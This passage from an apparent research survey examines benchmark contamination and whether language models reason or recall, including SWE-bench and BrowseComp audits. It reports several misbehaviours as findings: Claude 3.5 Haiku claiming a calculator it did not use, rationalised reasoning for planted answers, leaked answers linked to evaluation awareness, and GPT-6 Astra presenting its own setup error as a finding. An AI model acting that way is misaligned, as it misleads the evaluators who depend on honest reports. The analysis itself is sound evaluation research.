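It is debatable whether a gain on unseen problems should count as contamination, since students also prepare for exams by learning from similar problems. It depends on what the score is meant to measure. The 22 points are a real gain in skill at MuSR-style problems, but the score is misleading if people read it as a measure of general reasoning, because the model may have learned a procedure that works as long as problems keep the benchmark's usual form.

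### Unseen siblings as a flawed control

Both studies undermine a common test for contamination, which compares questions that a model saw with similar questions that it didn't. The contaminated MuSR model scored 87.9% on seen problems and 87.3% on similar unseen ones. An evaluator who treated the unseen half as a clean baseline would estimate the effect of contamination at 0.6 points, when it was more than 20. The comparison of *MATH-Perturb*'s training and test problems has the same limitation. It can detect memory of particular problems, as it did for MetaMath-13B, but it subtracts out whatever the model learned that helps with both groups.

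Paraphrasing the test doesn't solve the problem, because the gains can come from training on reworded questions. Angulo and colleagues recommend that evaluators choose a set of edits in advance, such as new names, new numbers and irrelevant clauses, and report how much the score changes. A large drop would be informative, but a model that relies on procedure recall could still answer correctly after all of these edits.

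Keeping a test set private doesn't fully prevent contamination either. Angulo and colleagues argue that secrecy prevents only direct leaks of the questions. Their example is a private genomics benchmark that experts write from published case reports. A model could have trained on the reports without seeing any of the questions.

### Measuring whether a model used what it saw

To show that a model used stored information, Singh (2026) built *LeakScale* from questions that nobody could answer by reasoning. Each of the 2,048 small database or Python tasks has an arbitrary key and four possible values. A private list matches each key to its value, so a model that hasn't seen the list can only guess and should be right 25% of the time.

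For each model and type of task, Singh trained two add-ons, each on a different half of the list. Every task therefore had one version of the model that had seen its answer and one that hadn't. Without having seen the answers, the models scored almost exactly 25%. Seeing them raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and type of task.

Since reasoning can't produce these gains, they must come from recall. Suppose a model recalls a share r of the answers and guesses the rest:

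accuracy = r + 0.25 × (1 − r)

The highest accuracy was 35.7%, which makes r about 14%. Each key-value pair had appeared 64 times in training, so even heavy exposure led to use in only a minority of cases. Singh ran the add-ons at reduced strength, so this share is weak evidence about real models.

The experiment is also a rare check on how well recalled answers survive rewording. The average gain was 6.33 points on the original wording and 6.28 on a paraphrase, so recall was almost unaffected. The gain fell to 4.05 points when the names and structure of the data or code changed too. The key stayed the same throughout, which gave the models a more dependable cue than most reworded questions would. Still, in the earlier worked example, a paraphrase test was useless when recall was this robust.

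Singh's comparison works because the pairings are arbitrary, so learning half of the list doesn't help with the other half. Learning half of a benchmark like MuSR would help with the rest, so both versions of the model would improve and the difference between them would again be close to zero. Measuring the full effect there requires a model that trained on none of the benchmark or its duplicates, like the clean models in the experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues. Usually only the developer can train one. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that outsiders report a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. If scores rise on the first benchmark but not on the second, the model has probably improved more at the test than at the subject.

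## Can written reasoning or internal activity show how an answer was produced?

Outsiders who can't train a second model for comparison can read the chain of thought, which may show how the model got from the question to the answer. Researchers who can run the model themselves can also examine the numbers it computes while producing the answer. Both provide evidence beyond the answer itself, which Block argued can't establish the process that produced it. But a model can write steps it didn't use, and researchers still have to interpret the internal numbers.

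### Changing a step in the solution

Suppose a model's solution to the baker problem begins "6 × 12 = 72". An evaluator changes this to "6 × 12 = 82" and lets the model continue. If it answers 82 − 50 = 32, the answer depended on the written step. If it still answers 22, it may have retrieved the answer without using that step, or corrected the mistake by multiplying again. The continuation can help distinguish these cases, since it may include a correction such as "wait, 6 × 12 is 72".

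Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, ran this kind of test on 13 models. Each model completed correct partial solutions to GSM8K problems and the same solutions with a false calculation inserted. The table shows the accuracy of seven of the models and the average for all 13.

| Model | Correct partial solution | False calculation inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
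| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |
| Average of all 13 | 96.4% | 78.4% |

The low scores are easier to interpret than the high ones. If Gemma 3 4B had mostly recalled final answers, a wrong number in the middle of the solution should have made little difference. Its large drop is evidence against that kind of recall, though a model reciting a whole solution could also fail after an unfamiliar number.

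The high scores could come from recall or repair, but some responses show repair. In one problem, the partial solution claimed that 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash wrote that the 89 was a typo, recalculated 33 and reached the correct total of 113. Mistral Large wrote that it would correct any mistakes, then used 33 without mentioning the 89. GPT-4o-mini, given 42 + 14 = 54 in another problem, halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28.

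Other changes reduced accuracy less. Accuracy fell by about 3 points on average when the partial solution attributed a false equation to the problem's author, and by less than half a point when it contained irrelevant remarks. Changing the units lowered accuracy by about 9 points, but this is weak evidence of bad reasoning because some questions didn't specify a unit, so a correct answer in seconds instead of minutes could be marked wrong.

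### Interrupting a reasoning model

Those partial solutions came from the dataset. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) instead interrupted nine open reasoning models partway through their own chains of thought, using 600 olympiad math problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems that all nine had solved.

The researchers cut each chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes. These included a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued the chain eight times and passed if at least five continuations reached the correct answer.

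Most models passed nearly every time, but the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worse. The models often recovered by expressing doubt. For example, after a passage about slavery appeared in a problem about a two-digit number, one model wrote "Wait, hold on" and returned to the problem. About 15% of sentences in undisturbed chains expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after most interruptions and returned to normal within about five sentences.

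Recovery also lengthened QwQ-32B's reasoning chains, by 167% after an inserted Wikipedia paragraph and by 16% after an inserted wrong step. The added length fits repair better than simple retrieval, but a model could also retrieve the answer and then write a long check.

Paraphrasing the chain so far lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. Because the paraphrases kept the content, this would usually suggest that the models depended on surface wording. Von Recum and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, that the paraphrases removed expressions of doubt and the models continued in the same confident style. Only 7.6% of the sentences that followed expressed doubt, and early paraphrases made some models' chains about 60% shorter.

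To test whether doubt helps, the researchers added the word "Wait" after each change in the logic problems. The pass rate rose by 7 to 21 percentage points when the change was the start of an unrelated chain of thought, but by only 0.2 to 3 points when it was a paraphrase. Doubt seems to help models recover, but its absence may not fully explain the harm from paraphrasing.

The choice of problems makes these results harder to interpret. Problems that nine models can all solve are likely to be easy or familiar, which makes both repair and recall more likely. Some failures may also have had nothing to do with the interruptions. If a model had to solve a problem only once to qualify, it could have been lucky. A model with a 60% chance of success on each attempt would fail the five-out-of-eight test 41% of the time even without interruptions.

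### Written reasoning against a planted memory

In these experiments, nobody knew which answers the models had stored. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, avoided this problem by fine-tuning a model to give specific wrong answers to multiple-choice questions it had answered correctly. Separately, they added a misleading cue to the model's chain of thought, such as a claim that a reliable expert favored option B.

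Both methods changed some answers in every model and subject tested. The most informative trials combined the two, with the cue and the planted memory pointing to different wrong answers. In these trials, R1-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions, followed the cue 37.8% of the time and the memory 38.1% of the time. After reinforcement learning on math and logic questions, those rates fell to 25.9% and 26.2%.

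Wang and colleagues interpret the fall in the cue rate as a shift toward reasoning. The fall is good evidence that the model became harder to mislead, but the cue rate is ambiguous. A model that follows a cue in its chain of thought is using what the chain says, and they treat this as evidence that reasoning influences the answer. Yet they also treat a low cue rate as evidence of strong reasoning, because the model stuck to its original argument. A model that ignored its chain of thought and retrieved the correct answer would also have a low cue rate.

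The planted memories also affected the models' written reasoning. Before the fine-tuning, one model correctly placed the Krebs cycle, a stage of cellular respiration, in the mitochondrial matrix. Afterward, it wrote several paragraphs arguing for the intermembrane space and chose that answer. Its chain of thought reads like an attempt to work out the answer, even though the researchers had trained the model to give it. Such justifications were more common in smaller models and in those that had learned by imitation.

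A chain of thought can mislead even when nobody has planted a memory. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, but analysis of its internal activity indicated that it had guessed.

Wang and colleagues also identified the R1-Llama-8B attention heads (components that move information between tokens) whose activity best predicted whether a planted memory would succeed. They then ran the fine-tuned model with these heads' activity replaced by the original model's, a technique called activation patching. This restored the original answer 87.2% of the time, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads.

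They conclude that the heads control the competition between reasoning and retrieval. A narrower explanation is that fine-tuning stored the false answers partly through these heads, so patching the heads undid the fine-tuning. To show that the heads also control ordinary recall, researchers would need to test them on answers the model learned in normal training.

### A direction for reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a more general signal. As a model processes a question, each layer updates a list of thousands of numbers for every token. The researchers recorded the numbers for the last token of the question, just before the model began to answer, and calculated

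r = average activity on reasoning questions − average activity on memory questions

Suppose there were only two numbers, averaging (4, 3) on reasoning questions and (1, 2) on memory questions. The direction r would be (3, 1), and activity further along it would look more like that of a typical reasoning question. To test whether the direction affects answers, the researchers added a multiple of it:

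new activity = old activity + α × r

With α = 0.1, activity of (2, 2) becomes (2.3, 2.1). The researchers used a positive α for reasoning questions and a negative α for memory questions, after tuning its size on separate questions. The table shows accuracy before and after this change in activity. PopQA is a set of factual questions. The researchers split MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, into reasoning and memory questions.

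| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 24.2% → 33.5% | 49.0% → 53.1% | 41.1% → 48.3% | 33.4% → 35.6% |
| Gemma2-9B | 29.2% → 44.7% | 61.9% → 63.5% | 37.5% → 50.1% | 29.2% → 30.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.8% → 21.7% | 35.1% → 36.2% | 37.8% → 43.6% | 30.1% → 30.9% |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.3% → 16.5% | 11.5% → 12.3% | 19.4% → 25.0% | 19.2% → 20.1% |

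The direction clearly affects performance, though mostly only slightly outside MMLU-Pro. Whether it separates reasoning from recall depends on the labels. GPT-4o scored each MMLU-Pro question from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning), and the researchers assigned whole datasets such as GSM8K to one side. Those labels describe what a question seems to require, but a model can recall the answer to a question labeled as reasoning. GPT-4o would label the baker problem as reasoning even if the model being tested had memorized it.

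Some of the labels are also debatable. One question labeled "memory" asks how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times higher. A student could either remember or work out that the speed doesn't change. In Llama3-8B, a question's position along the direction correlated strongly with GPT-4o's score (0.84), but this is partly circular because the same scores helped define the direction.

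Hong and colleagues also compared GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic. When they suppressed the reasoning direction, accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic, and slight suppression improved GSM8K scores a little. They suggest that the models had seen GSM8K and could answer it partly from memory. But GSM-Symbolic also has larger numbers, so anything that weakened a model's calculations could reduce its accuracy more on that benchmark.

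### Looking for the source of a changed answer

Another approach is to compare a model's internal activity on two versions of the same problem. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) paired 677 GSM8K problems with versions that had different names or number formats, such as "5 dollars" instead of "$5". It counted a flip when a model solved the original but failed the new version.

| Model | Flips, new names | Flips, new number format | Flips, all pairs | AUROC of internal index | Flips reversed by patching |
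|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% | 67.9% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% | 59.3% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% | 56.0% | 0 of 60 |

The flip rates for number formats are suspiciously high. Even if Mistral-7B had solved every original, it would have failed 63% of the problems after an edit as small as writing out "dollars". By comparison, Golsefid's paraphrases of GSM8K problems lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. A scoring program that misread some answers could produce many false flips.

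Han and colleagues calculated the internal index with a "logit lens", which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer's activity to see which token the model would predict at that point. The index is the share of layers at which the predictions for the two versions move further apart, counting from the layer where they first differ. It was higher for flips than for stable answers in all three models, but it separated the two poorly. Assuming bell-curve scores as before, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of Mistral-7B's stable answers would catch only 16% of its flips. The index also requires running both versions of the problem, so an evaluator could just compare the two answers.

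Patching was more revealing in Llama-3-8B, where copying the activity for the changed tokens from the original run reversed 43 of 60 flips. Those failures therefore depended on activity that the researchers could change. Patching almost never worked in the other two models. Even where it worked, finding where a flip arose doesn't show whether the model miscalculated or failed to retrieve a stored answer.

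### Calculating one answer and reciting another

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small models from scratch to be certain which answers came from memory. In one task, a four-layer model learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples, 5% of which had random wrong answers that the model could learn only by memorizing them. For example, the training data gave 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485.

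Early in training, the model gave the correct sums for nearly all the corrupted examples, although it had never seen those sums. Later it memorized the wrong sums and reproduced them almost perfectly, while still adding new numbers correctly.

The model had partly calculated the correct sum before it gave the memorized one. Du and colleagues used a logit lens on the first digit of the answer. At the third layer, they found the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorized digit about 10% of the time. At the fourth and last layer, they found the correct digit about 0% of the time and the memorized digit about 100% of the time.

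Another task used questions such as "Who is the boss of the neighbor of Adam?", which require the model to identify the neighbor first. Some of these questions had wrong answers in the training data. Erasing the neighbor's identity from the model's internal activity made the model worse at working out answers and, to a lesser extent, at reciting the memorized wrong ones. Recall had come to depend on an intermediate result that a simple lookup wouldn't need.

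Signs of calculation may therefore not prove that a model reasoned. Even if a model has memorized 22 as the answer to the baker problem, researchers might still find 72 in its internal activity, and erasing the 72 might disrupt the answer. Du and colleagues used tiny models with no other training and no written reasoning, so it is unclear how often this happens in larger models.

### Arithmetic between recall and reasoning

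Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a mixture of mechanisms in an ordinary language model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. They measured curvature, which is how sharply the model's prediction error rises when its weights change slightly in a given direction. Directions that many inputs rely on have high curvature on average, while a direction that matters for only one memorized passage has low average curvature because changing the weights along it leaves almost all other inputs unaffected.

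The researchers removed the low-curvature parts from three layers. The model had been able to recite nearly all of a set of training passages word for word, but after the edit it could recite only 3.4%. Other abilities suffered less:

| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text provided | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
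| Math | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit damaged math more than factual recall. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as before and correctly set up 20 + 80 + 160, but gave a total of 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't say whether the original model had memorized such sums or used specialized weights to calculate them precisely.

The edit therefore isn't a simple test of whether a math answer was recalled. If the model no longer answered 22, it might have lost either a stored answer or the ability to multiply.

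### Tracing steps in larger models

Circuit tracing aims to follow the computation behind a single answer. As *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) explains, researchers build a more interpretable approximation of the model and draw a graph of how its internal features affect one another and the output. Each connection's strength is the source feature's activity multiplied by its influence on the target.

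In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally represented Texas before answering Austin, and the paper reports that the researchers could manipulate that step. *ADAG* (2026) describes very similar circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. The model recalls both facts but has to combine them, so this answer involves both recall and reasoning.

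In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), models sometimes answered a two-step question correctly but failed when asked about its first step alone. This happened for 25% of Arabic and 33% of Chinese questions. The document containing the first fact still contributed to the answer, so failing the separate question didn't mean the model had skipped the step.

Outsiders can't trace the strongest commercial models because their developers keep the weights private. Even when the weights are available, the graph describes an approximation of the model on one prompt, and researchers have often had to interpret it by hand. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) extends the approach to written reasoning by building a separate graph for each step.

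The most convincing internal test would replace an intermediate result instead of erasing it. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) uses a version of this test, comparing runs that differ in one intermediate fact to measure how much the answer depends on it. In the baker problem, researchers would replace the internal 72 with 82. A model that had memorized the answer might still give 22, or it might give an unrelated number, but it would be unlikely to give 32. If the answer changed to 32, the model must have subtracted 50 from the replacement, although it could still have been following a stored procedure.

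## How far can capability scores be trusted?

Most people who rely on a benchmark score have only a percentage and perhaps a few lines about how the developer measured it. They can't trace the model's circuits or train a second model for comparison. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published enough about a flawed benchmark for outsiders to estimate how far its scores were off.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

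SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the code from before the bug was fixed, then writes its own fix, which hidden tests check. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 after engineers screened 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, and developers routinely quoted scores on it when launching new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning it: models had seen some of the tasks and fixes in training, and many of the hidden tests were faulty.

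To look for recall, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, tests and original human-written fix. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details, and it could change its approach after each reply. One judge model rated how much task-specific information the replies contained, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself.

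All three models reproduced details of some tasks. In the most striking case, Gemini was given only the ID of a task about usernames in Django, a popular web framework, and wrote the correct fix with the right line numbers.

The other two published examples are weaker evidence. Opus quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but the fix for that task deletes those lines, so every model is given them at the start. Reciting them is no advantage, though knowing where to look would save some work. GPT-5.2 recalled a condition that a fix added to Django's login code, and OpenAI describes its output as the exact fix. But GPT-5.2 put the condition a few lines too early, before the code that looks for a username supplied under another label, such as an email address. Its version would lock out users who log in that way.

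These examples show that models have seen benchmark material and can reproduce it, but a score rises only if the model uses what it has stored. The best evidence of such use comes from GPT-5.2's chain of thought on another Django task. The tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote that this parameter might have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2, and decided to implement it. In all, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, but OpenAI doesn't say how many it solved with this kind of knowledge.

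Tests can make such tasks nearly impossible. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a detail that a correct fix didn't need, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In 26, the tests checked for features beyond those described. For example, one description covered a single bug, while its tests covered three. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

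Recall raises the score and faulty tests lower it, so the two errors partly cancel. Suppose that nobody could solve the 82 flawed tasks without inside knowledge. An uncontaminated model could then score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. GPT-5.2 scored 80.0%, or 400 tasks, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. If its 31 surprising successes were all among the flawed tasks and all came from recall, it solved 369 of the 418 sound ones:

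Score without the 31 tasks: 369 / 500 = 74%

Share of sound tasks solved: 369 / 418 = 88%

Under these assumptions, recall inflated the published score of 80% by six points, but the score still understated how well GPT-5.2 did on fair tasks. The estimate leaves out any fixes that GPT-5.2 recalled for fair tasks and any flaws in the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit.

A six-point difference matters more in a comparison between models. The best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's announcement. A model that had seen more of the fixes than its predecessor could have made that whole gain without programming any better, although OpenAI's evidence doesn't show that this happened.

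Faulty benchmarks are common enough that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has started auditing them. In one batch of reviews, it rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and could not judge four others because they came with too little information (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### When the answers are on the web

A model that can browse the web may find a leaked answer during the test, even if it hasn't memorized it. BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark, tests how well models find specific facts online. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered its BrowseComp scores after an improved detection system flagged more "unintended solutions". Anthropic links the correction to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

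The table combines the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 with those Anthropic published for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the single-agent scores, Anthropic marked the flagged answers wrong. For the multi-agent scores, it blocked the leaks and reran the questions.

| Model and setup | Flagged answers | Correct when rerun | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | – | 83.97% | 83.73% |
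| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | 8 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | – | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | 5 | 82.62% | 82.07% |

Each correction was less than one percentage point. When the models were rerun without the leak, 13 of the 22 flagged answers were right again. If Anthropic had marked all 11 of Opus's flagged multi-agent answers wrong, it would have taken off about 0.9 points instead of 0.24 and penalized the model for questions it could solve.

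The flagged questions were probably harder than average for Sonnet. If it had its usual 82% chance of getting each one right, it would get five or fewer of the 11 right less than 1% of the time. Leaks may therefore matter most on questions that a model would otherwise get wrong.

The corrected scores could still be slightly too high. The new detector found cases that the old one missed, and a better one might find more. But at least a developer can inspect a log of the pages a model opened. Recall from training leaves no such log, so an evaluator can't block the leaked text and run the question again.

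### Fresh tests

One remedy is to test models on material that didn't exist when they were trained. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, it was concerned that the model's exposure to old software vulnerabilities might have affected its scores on security benchmarks, so it built a new test from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra still ran its own code on the target systems substantially more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which it can't have recalled.

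This is good evidence that recalling old answers doesn't explain Astra's security skills. The comparison with Sol is a little less certain, because a newer model may have trained on more recent data. A three-month window excludes training data only if it starts after training ended for both models. OpenAI also wrote the test and ran it on its own model, and outsiders can't check the benchmark because they don't have access to it.

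New test questions can also end up in the training data of later models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for high school students held in February 2025. The model's training data ran until May, and Anthropic warns that contamination may have inflated the score.

Regenerating a test with new numbers keeps it fresh for longer, though it doesn't rule out procedure recall.

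### Private tests

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming tasks, and calls for more benchmarks that experts write in private. The same questioning by GPT-5 revealed far fewer and milder signs of recall on SWE-bench Pro, and no model produced a complete fix word for word. But OpenAI has been reporting results on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, which can leak in the same way as its predecessor.

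Keeping a test's questions secret doesn't stop a developer from training on others of the same type. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles about colored grids, has both public and private questions. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 on the public questions from the first version, and the model scored 94% on the private ones. That score fairly measures skill at ARC-AGI puzzles, but the gains might not carry over to other kinds of problem. The result on the second version is more informative because Anthropic did no training specifically for it. Opus 4.6 scored 68.8% on the private questions, compared with 37.6% for Opus 4.5, and leaked answers are unlikely to explain the gain.

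Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, looked for a general effect of privacy across 60 benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. To measure this, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty in that gap:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

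saturation index = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means the top five scores are too close to tell apart. The index was at least 0.7, which the researchers call high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Public and private benchmarks had similar indexes, with no statistically significant difference.

If leaked questions were the main reason that the top models' scores converge, private benchmarks should have stayed more spread out. The finding is only weak evidence against contamination as the whole explanation of rising scores, because just four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if private benchmarks were half as likely to saturate as public ones, at least two of the four would still look saturated about a quarter of the time.

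The study also can't show that private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones, although its first hypothesis is phrased in terms of speed. The index describes the scores at one moment, and it can be high even when all the scores are low. For example, a private benchmark on which five models all scored 20% would count as highly saturated.

The claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends on how the standard error is calculated. To keep huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate it as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. Anthropic's system card lists five models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, ranging from 76.2% to 80.9%. If the test's 500 questions are treated as about 22, those scores give a high saturation index of 0.86. Using all 500 gives a low index of 0.04. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index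 for their whole collection using the actual number of questions, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation category. Comparisons between groups, such as public and private benchmarks, are therefore safer than the overall count.

Benchmarks with more questions also looked less saturated, which is partly why Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests. Some of that relationship is built into the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. The advice is still sound, because a longer test can detect smaller differences between models.

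### Problems that nobody had solved

The strongest evidence against answer recall comes from questions that had no known answer. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

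No training text contained either proof. A model that could only recite the literature would have reported that both problems were open. A correct answer to a problem with new numbers is only weak evidence against answer recall, but recall has practically no chance of producing an unpublished proof. Luck doesn't explain the proofs either, because a model might guess a short answer like 22 but not a long proof.

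An anecdote in the LessWrong post *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* fits with this. The post quotes a commenter who gave its list of problems solved by an OpenAI model to Anthropic's Fable and asked what process could have produced the list.

The top guess was a fictional scenario about what superhuman mathematics would look like. Fable evidently had no stored knowledge of those results, though this is only weak evidence about what the OpenAI model had stored.

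The proofs don't rule out recall of methods. Mathematicians build new proofs largely from known techniques, and a model could do the same with techniques from its training data. A proof that misapplies a method would fail the check, but the search that led to a valid proof could include thousands of misapplied methods. Suppose a model applies stored methods almost blindly and has a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt. In 5,000 independent attempts, it would have a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once, and the checker would identify the attempt that worked.

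A famous proof doesn't validate a benchmark score. A benchmark usually measures how often a model is right in one attempt, without a checker or a mathematician to guide it. The published proofs are also selected successes, and we can't calculate a success rate without knowing the number of failures. Even a perfect record on open problems wouldn't make the 31 suspicious tasks in GPT-5.2's SWE-bench score less suspicious.

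### Tests on real work

Epoch AI tested models on work that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

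In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person who understood the experiment would have recognized the flaw.

In the November round, which included newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on Epoch's index of benchmark results. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with Fable on that index but averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points lower than Fable. Two models with nearly equal benchmark results can therefore differ a lot in usefulness.

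Partial scores also make a model look closer to doing the job than it is. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. With an 82% chance, it would meet all ten about 14% of the time.

These failures do not establish that benchmark scores come from recall. Hong did find that models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts, which fits procedure recall. But the work also required taste, context and a sense of what matters, and a model could lack these and still reason well about precise questions. The contrast with the open problems may have more to do with checking, since a computer can find errors in a proof but no program can detect that a chart is cluttered.

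The work tests measure progress imperfectly, because dropping tasks that models have mastered keeps the average down. Epoch, for example, removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Scores have clearly risen, however, on the Remote Labor Index, which has people judge whether AI can complete real freelance projects as well as a paid professional. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. The newer models also had better supporting software, so not all of the gain comes from the models.

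### What a score report should include

Supporting software can change how models compare even when nobody suspects contamination. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands, Anthropic's summary table gives Opus 4.6 65.4% and OpenAI's model 64.7%, the latter using OpenAI's own Codex software. Anthropic also reports that GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% with the same software that Opus used, so Opus's lead was either 0.7 or 7.9 points. Readers need both results, because the smaller lead comes from testing each model in a favorable setup and the larger one from testing them under equal conditions.

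The questions can also differ. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch runs only 484 of the 500 tasks and significantly upgraded its software in February 2026. Its scores from before and after the upgrade aren't directly comparable, and neither set is quite comparable with a developer's score on all 500 tasks.

A useful report would therefore contain at least the following:

| What to report | Why it matters |
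|---|---|
| Exact model, effort setting, tools and software | Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% on Terminal-Bench at low effort and 65.4% at maximum effort. |
| Number of attempts allowed | On SRE-Bench, a test of analyzing compiled programs, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. |
| Questions used, and which are known to be faulty | The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of SWE-bench Verified. |
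| Margin of error | A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.8 points, even if the model's answers never vary. |
| Dates of the questions and of the training data | A fresh test is clean only if it postdates training. |
| Evidence of exposure, reproduction and use, listed separately | A model may have seen a fix without being able to reproduce it or needing to use it. |
| Web access, blocked pages and later corrections | Anthropic's reruns showed which BrowseComp answers depended on leaks. |
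| Results on edited questions, including how often the old answer came back | A return of the old answer is much more specific to recall than a drop in accuracy. |
| Results on edits that break the usual method | New numbers alone can't detect procedure recall. |
| A second benchmark from the same field | Gains on only one benchmark suggest practice at that test. |

Developers already have the settings, dates and logs, so they can supply them with little effort. Edited questions take more work, because someone has to write them and check the answers. That work is easiest to justify when a decision depends on a small difference in scores. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% and GPT-5.2 scored 80.0%. The standard error of that 0.9-point difference would be about 2.5 points if the two models had faced separate sets of 500 tasks. They faced the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison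 would be more precise, but readers can make one only if the developers publish the result for every task.

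## How far can alignment evaluations be trusted?

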